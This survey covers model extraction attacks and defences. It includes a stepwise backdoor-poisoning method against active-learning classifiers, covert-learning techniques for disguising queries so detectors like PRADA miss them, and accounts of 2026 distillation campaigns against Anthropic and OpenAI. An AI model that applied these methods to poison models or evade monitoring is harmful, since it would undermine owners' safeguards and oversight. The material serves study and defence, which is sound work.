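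Suppose the true weight vector is (0, 1). The inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) are mirror images, equally far from the boundary, and each is more likely to get a yes than a no. If both get a yes, their sum is (0, 1.6), which points in the same direction as the true weight vector. Every input has a mirror image that is equally likely to get a yes, so over many queries the parts perpendicular to the true weight vector cancel. The part along it remains because the answers are correct more often than not.

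With d features and truthful labels, the average has a length of about 0.8/√d in the right direction. The sideways parts don't fully cancel, leaving a random remainder of length about 1/√m after m queries. The error is the ratio of the remainder to the correct part, about 1.25√(d/m), so with 64 features, 10,000 queries give an error of about 0.1. The random classifiers multiply the number of queries needed by 1 + dσ². For σ = 0.1, 64 features require only 64% more queries, because a random input in 64 dimensions is typically about 0.125 from the boundary, and most labels at that distance are true.

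In the team's experiments, an error of about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, or $1, and an error of about 0.001 took roughly 10 million, or $1,000. The 0.001 figure seems loose, since the formula gives an error of 0.003 for 64 features and 0.0014 for the 13 features of the wine data. A copy with an error of 0.1 mislabels about 3% of evenly spread inputs.

The proved bound is much higher. For 64 features and an error of 0.1, it comes to 134 million queries with δ = 0.01, even for a small σ. The team divided its constant by 100 or 1,000 in the experiments. The attacker also has to supply an upper limit for σ, but can check it afterwards. If the limit is far too low, the labels are noisier than expected and the average comes out too short, so the attacker tries again with a higher limit. (The paper's text says to reduce the limit, but its proofs imply the opposite.)

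Averaging defeats the defence only if a rough copy is good enough. By the same formula, an error of 0.0001 would take about 16 billion queries, or $1.6 million, compared with nine cents without the defence. Choosing inputs more cleverly cannot restore the logarithmic growth, because two weight vectors that differ by a small ε give a yes with nearly the same probability on every input. Telling them apart takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε².

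Chandrasekaran and colleagues also cite general bounds with the same growth rate. Let ν be the error rate of the owner's own model on the altered labels, and let ε be the amount by which the copy's error rate may exceed it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for learners whose inputs come from a fixed distribution are:

- **Random examples:** d(ν + ε)/ε² labels are enough, and some distributions require that many.
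- **Active learning:** some distributions require dν²/ε² labels. The known upper bound multiplies this by a factor that depends on how quickly the region of disagreement between good classifiers shrinks.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces through the origin, it equals the number of features. With d = 64, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the first expression gives about 6.5 million labels and the second 640,000. Choosing queries still reduces the number of labels, but by a factor of about ten instead of exponentially. Both figures are for the worst case, in which the false labels may fall exactly where the learner needs true ones. Constant flips are spread evenly, which is why dimension coupling needs so few queries.

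### Distorting the scores

An owner who returns a score for each class can distort the scores without changing which class scores highest, so honest customers who use only the label lose nothing. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested several such defences against attackers who know how the distortion works. They considered only distortions that give the same result for the same history of queries, because an attacker can average out random distortions by repeating a query.

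The attacker applies the owner's distortion to many possible score vectors and records the results in a table. When the service returns a distorted vector, the attacker looks up all the true vectors that could have produced it and takes their average. This undid most earlier defences. One defence reduced the accuracy of a copied object classifier from 83.0% to 66.2% when the attacker trained directly on the distorted scores, but using the lookup table brought it back to 82.8%.

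The stronger version of ModelGuard makes the distortion impossible to reverse by giving many different inputs the same scores. For each class, the owner keeps a list of past score vectors in which that class came first. If a new vector is close enough to one on the list, the owner returns the first match. Otherwise, the owner returns the new vector and adds it to the end of the list. The distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores, which can be at most 2, and the experiments allowed a distance of up to 1.

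Suppose the first input gets scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A second input, with true scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is 0.6 away from the first, so the customer receives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 again. A third input, with scores of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.3, is 1.08 away and starts a new entry. The owner always returns the first match instead of the nearest, so that the answer for an input doesn't change as the list grows. An attacker could use such changes to estimate the input's true scores.

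The attackers queried 50,000 ordinary photographs or generated inputs from a starting set of 1,000. This table shows the accuracy of the best copy obtained by any of the attacks:

| Dataset | Hidden model | Copy, no defence | Copy, ModelGuard | Copy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 (birds) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
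| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

ModelGuard keeps the labels truthful, so an attacker can discard the scores and run the best label-only attack. No defence that preserves the labels can therefore protect a model better than returning the labels alone, so ModelGuard's apparent advantage over label-only access on three of the four datasets can't be real. ModelGuard does give honest customers some information about confidence, while protecting the model nearly as well as label-only access.

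But that information may mislead customers. In the example above, a customer who has a human review every prediction below 80% confidence would not have the second input reviewed, because its score of 0.6 appears as 0.9.

Some defences do change labels. Adaptive Misinformation gives misleading answers for inputs that look unlike the training data. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it reduced the accuracy that honest customers received by 1.5 percentage points on Caltech256, 1.0 on CUB200 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100. The copy made by the best attack lost at most 0.4 points on any of the three, and on CUB200 it was slightly better than without the defence.

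### Errors that do not average out

Wang and colleagues argue that owners should add errors that depend on one another, because independent errors cancel out when answers are averaged. One way is to add similar errors to answers that are close together in the sequence. If the correlation between errors k queries apart falls as k^(−0.1), averaging 10,000 answers leaves about 40% of the noise's variance, up to a constant factor, compared with 0.01% if the errors were independent.

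An owner who knows how the attacker learns can add errors that do more damage. In one simulation, the owner's model is the curve (2x − 1)², and the attacker fits polynomials of various degrees and chooses one by a standard criterion that penalises complexity. With truthful answers, 20 queries were enough to copy the model exactly. The owner's defence, Order Disguise, adds errors shaped like a polynomial of higher degree. The attacker then chooses too high a degree and gets a curve that fits the answers but predicts badly elsewhere. Of the defences tested, only this one made the copy's error larger than the error in the answers honest customers received. Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two errors can grow without limit as the number of queries increases.

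The researchers also tested a hate-speech detector trained on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 85% accuracy. At one cent per query, that would cost $10, while labelling the original training data at one cent per comment would cost about $1,600. Randomly shuffling some of the scores hardly hindered the attacker.

Their own defence, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the queries and raises its score in every answer. The copies then labelled almost every comment as normal and found hardly any toxic ones. The defence worked at every level of utility loss they tried, but it also alters the answers honest customers get. If the owner adds 2 to the logarithm of the "normal" score, a comment with a 60% probability of being toxic appears to have only a 17% probability. A moderator using a 50% cutoff would let it through.

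The shift also preserves the ranking of comments by how likely they are to be toxic. An attacker who suspects a shift could label a few comments by hand and choose a lower cutoff for the copy. The attacker in the experiment trained on the answers without correcting for the shift.

A more basic limitation is that Order Disguise and Misleading Shift look at all the queries before answering any, so they cannot be used against an attacker who waits for each answer before choosing the next input. Wang and colleagues list the best attacks and defences for this case as an open problem.

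### Attacks on the learner

In model extraction, the labeller is the extractor's opponent. Companies that use active learning to improve their own models can face opponents too, because the candidate inputs often come from outsiders. A typical system collects new inputs from users, picks those for which the current model's predictions are least certain, and has people label them before retraining. Anyone who can predict which inputs the system will pick can influence what the model learns by submitting such inputs.

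Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021), in *Double-Cross Attacks*, used this to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give a label of the attacker's choice. Suppose a website uses an image classifier to block offensive advertisements:

1. The attacker queries the classifier to design a faint pattern that makes it uncertain about harmless images.
2. The attacker uploads harmless advertisements with this pattern. The system selects them because the classifier is uncertain, and the human labellers, who don't notice the pattern, correctly mark them as acceptable.
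3. After retraining, the classifier associates the pattern with acceptable images.
4. The attacker adds a stronger version of the pattern to offensive advertisements, and the classifier lets them through.

In step 1, the attacker needs the same access as an extractor. If the service returns scores, the attacker adjusts the pattern until the gap between the two highest scores is small. If it returns only labels, the attacker looks for patterns that make the classifier mislabel the image, since mislabeling usually means the classifier is uncertain.

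The retrained classifiers gave the attacker's label to over 90% of images with the pattern and were as accurate as before on ordinary ones. The planted images made up less than 0.1% of the training data for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The researchers also sent 1,000 images, some with the pattern, to human labellers through Amazon's SageMaker service. All the images with the pattern passed the service's default selection rule, and 98.1% of them received the label the attacker wanted. Ordinary images received the expected label 99.1% of the time.

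*Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, also from 2021, describes a poisoning attack on systems that combine active learning with a model trained for another task. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025), Zhi, Wang and colleagues tested three common rules for choosing which inputs to label. They altered images imperceptibly so that they would score as highly uncertain under these rules. With 0.5% to 1% of the data poisoned, their backdoor worked up to 94% of the time.

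Extractors are vulnerable to planted inputs if they collect photographs from the internet, but not if they invent every input themselves. Suspicious inputs are difficult for any active learner to filter out because, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out, the inputs that look anomalous are often the ones the model can learn most from.

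## Detecting an extraction from its queries

An owner who alters answers harms honest customers along with extractors, unless the owner can tell them apart. The obvious evidence is the queries. The owner sees all of them, and most of the algorithms described so far send inputs that no customer would:

| Attack | Pattern in the queries |
|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek, halfspaces | Inputs that differ in a single feature, by steps that double and then halve |
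| Ellipsoid method and dimension coupling, halfspaces | Inputs ever closer to the decision boundary, with a yes about half the time |
| Kushilevitz and Mansour, decision trees | Pairs of inputs that agree on one block of features and otherwise look random |
| L*, automata | Every stored prefix, extended by every symbol |
| Carlini and colleagues, ReLU networks | Long runs of inputs along straight lines, some of them a tiny step apart |

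In the attack on the 64-feature digit classifier, the last queries lie within about 0.0001 of the boundary. An input of the same length that points in a random direction comes that close about once in 1,600 tries, so even five such queries in a row are strong evidence of an extraction.

### Measuring the distances between queries

PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, was an early attempt to detect these patterns automatically. For each new query, it measures the distance to the closest earlier query from the same customer that got the same label. These distances roughly follow a bell curve when the inputs are natural, such as photographs, but usually don't when the inputs are invented. For example, a bisection that starts from two images 16 units apart produces distances of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. PRADA runs the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for bell curves,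 on each customer's distances and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor. Juuti and colleagues reported that it caught every earlier extraction attack with no false alarms.

That result depends on which customers and attackers they tested. A customer who sends successive frames of a video would also produce many tiny distances. Some attackers in Tang and colleagues' experiments sent ordinary photographs, and an attacker who does this produces much the same distances as anyone else. PRADA also needs a fairly long history from one customer, so an attacker can avoid it by spreading the queries over many accounts.

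In 2018, Kesarwani and colleagues proposed a different kind of monitor, which estimates how much a customer, or a group of customers working together, could have learned about the model from the answers so far. This doesn't depend on the queries looking odd, but an honest customer who uses the service heavily can also get a high estimate.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem, because extractors are rare. Suppose a service has a million customers, of whom 100 are extracting the model. If a detector catches all 100 but also flags 0.1% of the others, it flags about 1,000 honest customers, and about ten in eleven of its alarms are false.

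Still, forcing extractors to imitate honest customers makes them use more queries. An attacker who can only send random applications needs about 3,000 queries to copy a single cutoff, instead of ten. Some classes of model have no known fast method of learning from random examples, so a good detector might make extracting them infeasible.

### Two requirements for a defence

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, describe the contest between query monitors and attackers as a game of cat and mouse in which neither side had any rigorous guarantee. Karchmer later made the owner's side precise in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). An observational defence is, roughly, one that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It has two requirements:

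- **Completeness.** Honest clients can use the model freely.
- **Soundness.** The defence catches clients who are extracting the model and stops them from reconstructing it.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A defence that never raises an alarm is complete, and one that blocks everybody is sound.

If a defence meets both conditions, the owner may be able to prove that the model is safe. The defence stops every client whose queries don't resemble random inputs from honest customers, so an extractor has to learn from random examples. If that is infeasible for typical models in the class, not just the hardest ones, extraction fails. According to Karchmer, this argument describes how earlier detectors work.

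But a detector can only check whether queries look random, and queries can look random without being random.

### Covert learning

Canetti and Karchmer imagine a biologist who runs experiments in a laboratory where anyone can watch, but who wants to be the only one to learn from the results. As far as they knew, anyone who saw the queries and answers of an existing algorithm, such as Kushilevitz and Mansour's, could learn the function too. With the noisy parities described earlier, for example, an observer would notice the repeated strings with a single 1 and could read the secret subset from the answers.

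In covert learning, an observer with limited computing power sees every query and every answer. The learner has to meet two conditions anyway:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above that of the best function in its chosen hypothesis class.
2. There is a fast program, the simulator, that receives only random labelled examples and produces fake records of queries and answers. No fast program can tell these from real records.

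The simulator isn't given the learner's choice of hypothesis class and can't choose which inputs to query. So anything an observer can work out from the real record, they could work out from random examples. The observer sees genuine answers, so the definition can't require that they learn nothing.

Covert learning is interesting only for classes that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn with queries. Halfspaces don't qualify, because an extractor willing to send more queries can copy one from random inputs and has no need to disguise them.

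The proofs assume that learning parity with noise is hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can recover the secret subset of bits behind a noisy parity from random examples. With n-bit strings and no wrong labels, about n examples are enough to solve for the subset. With 10% errors, a solver could keep drawing batches of n examples until one contains no errors. This takes about 200 batches for n = 50, but about 6 × 10⁴⁵ for n = 1,000. Faster methods are known, but none runs in polynomial time.

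Under this assumption, Canetti and Karchmer give covert algorithms for three tasks, all with inputs that are uniformly random strings of n bits:

- **Noisy parities.** Here they assume that the problem stays hard when errors are rare and the secret subset is small. The chance of a wrong label and the chance that a given bit belongs to the subset are both 1/√n, or 1% for 10,000 bits.
- **Large parity weights.** For any yes/no function, the learner finds the parities that have large weights, as long as each involves at most about log n features.
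- **Decision trees.** The learner predicts any yes/no function almost as well as the best decision tree of polynomial size.

The last two need a stronger version of the assumption, called subexponential hardness: for some constant c above zero, no algorithm whose running time grows as 2 to the power nᶜ can solve noisy parities.

Karchmer used covert learning to prove that no efficient observational defence can be sound while also meeting a basic form of completeness. The result applies to hidden models that a polynomial-size decision tree can express, and it depends on the stronger assumption.

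Suppose a detector blocks 0.1% of honest clients, whose inputs are random. If it blocked noticeably more than 0.1% of covert extractors, anyone could use the detector to tell covert queries from random ones, which the second condition rules out. The detector therefore misses about 99.9% of covert extractors. The extractor doesn't need to know how the detector works, and can choose all the queries in advance.

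### What the limit leaves open

Honest customers rarely send random bits. Where a service encodes categories as bits, most random strings are invalid, and the owner can reject them. Karchmer extended covert learning to some distributions in which the features are independent but not evenly balanced, though only for functions that depend on about log n features. Real features are usually related, as income and loan size are, and the theorem doesn't cover such dependence.

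Noisy parities can hide an extraction only if the model also has many features. If it has 13 yes/no features, an observer can find the secret subset by trying all 8,192 possibilities.

Limiting the number of queries per account may stop an extraction that a detector misses. The proofs guarantee only that the number of queries is polynomial, so a covert attack may need far more of them than an open one. The counting bound holds however well the attacker disguises the queries. But the limit has to be high enough for honest customers, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. With a limit of 1,000 queries per account, an attack that needs a million queries takes 1,000 accounts, so the owner has to check who is behind each account. The theorem doesn't apply to such checks, because it concerns only what an owner can infer from the queries.

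It also doesn't settle whether covert extraction is possible for trained neural networks or language models. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) remark in *Covert Quantum Learning* that the 2021 model has led to few new algorithms, perhaps because its definition is so strict.

### When the observer can change the answers

An owner who suspects that a client is extracting the model can send that client false answers instead of blocking the account. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses when they suspect distillation.

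In Canetti and Karchmer's second model, covert verifiable learning, the observer can also change any answer, but the learner has some random examples with correct labels. If the observer changes nothing, the learner succeeds as before. Otherwise, the learner may reject the whole exchange. The probability that it accepts and ends up with a poor hypothesis is at most δ.

The results depend on who else knows the correct examples:

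- If the observer learns them only after the exchange, the guarantee covers decision trees of polynomial size.
- If the observer knows them from the start, the learner can still find the large parity weights of formulas that are an "or" of polynomially many "and" conditions.
- If the observer never learns them, and the function depends on only about log n features, the guarantee needs no assumption about noisy parities. Even an observer with unlimited computing power gains nothing beyond random examples.

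To check the owner's answers for countermeasures, an extractor would have to get correct examples from a source the owner doesn't suspect, such as an account the owner trusts. The US agencies report that Chinese companies already do a rougher version of this check by evaluating the quality of the answers they collect.

Anand and colleagues remove the hardness assumption by giving the learner a different kind of access. A simple example that doesn't involve quantum computing is learning the error-free parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits. The learner publicly collects 90 examples, none of which follows from the others, which leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible subsets. It then picks the right one using a private source that gives only approximate averages. An observer who saw only the public examples has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the subset.

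Anand and colleagues' main results are for researchers who rely on someone else's quantum equipment. Some of their methods hide which measurements the researcher cares about, and others hide the object under study. The methods that hide the object cover two problems for which quantum queries have an exponential advantage over ordinary ones, but for those problems the protection holds only against eavesdroppers with certain physical limits. These methods also need a private source of data, which a customer extracting a model usually lacks because every answer comes from the owner.

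### What providers did in 2026

The prompts that distillers send to language models are ordinary text, so they have no decision boundary to cluster around. Anthropic wrote in February that a single prompt may look harmless, but that tens of thousands of variations on it do not when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target the same narrow ability. It also found accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised timing. The US agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

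One account's queries may reveal very little. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June, accounts averaged only about 26 exchanges a day each. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This disguise is much cruder than covert learning and has no proof of concealment, but it made detection harder. Anthropic responded with classifiers, tools that look for coordination between accounts, and stricter checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that distillers had exploited most.

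In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation aimed at its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. The company first noticed the operation in early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users fitted the pattern on July 24 and 25. An average of four prompts per user is far too few for a test like PRADA, so OpenAI presumably relied on the prompts' contents or on links between accounts. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation.

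OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw the operators had used. It attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, but Johnson notes that it gave no technical evidence. The published figures count suspicious prompts and users, but don't show how much reasoning the operators obtained or how many of those users were innocent.

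Anthropic based its October estimate of a 90 to 99% drop in harvested data on what it called early evidence. The estimate refers to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), so the number of exchanges may have fallen by much less.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes three kinds of measure behind this estimate. Anthropic restricted access to the reasoning, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive by tightening usage limits and charging for blocked requests. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

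Fewer reasoning tokens don't necessarily make the copies much worse. In Anthropic's own tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before this training, it is unclear how much the summaries contributed.

Anthropic put the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. A developer who sends 10,000 harmless requests a day could still have up to ten of them blocked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that the developer may also have to pay for the blocked requests.

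In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests cover only the attacks that OpenAI's testers tried, and real distillers may find others.

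O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. The defences also cost providers money. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. It also warned that distillers could switch to less protected models if other companies did not do the same.
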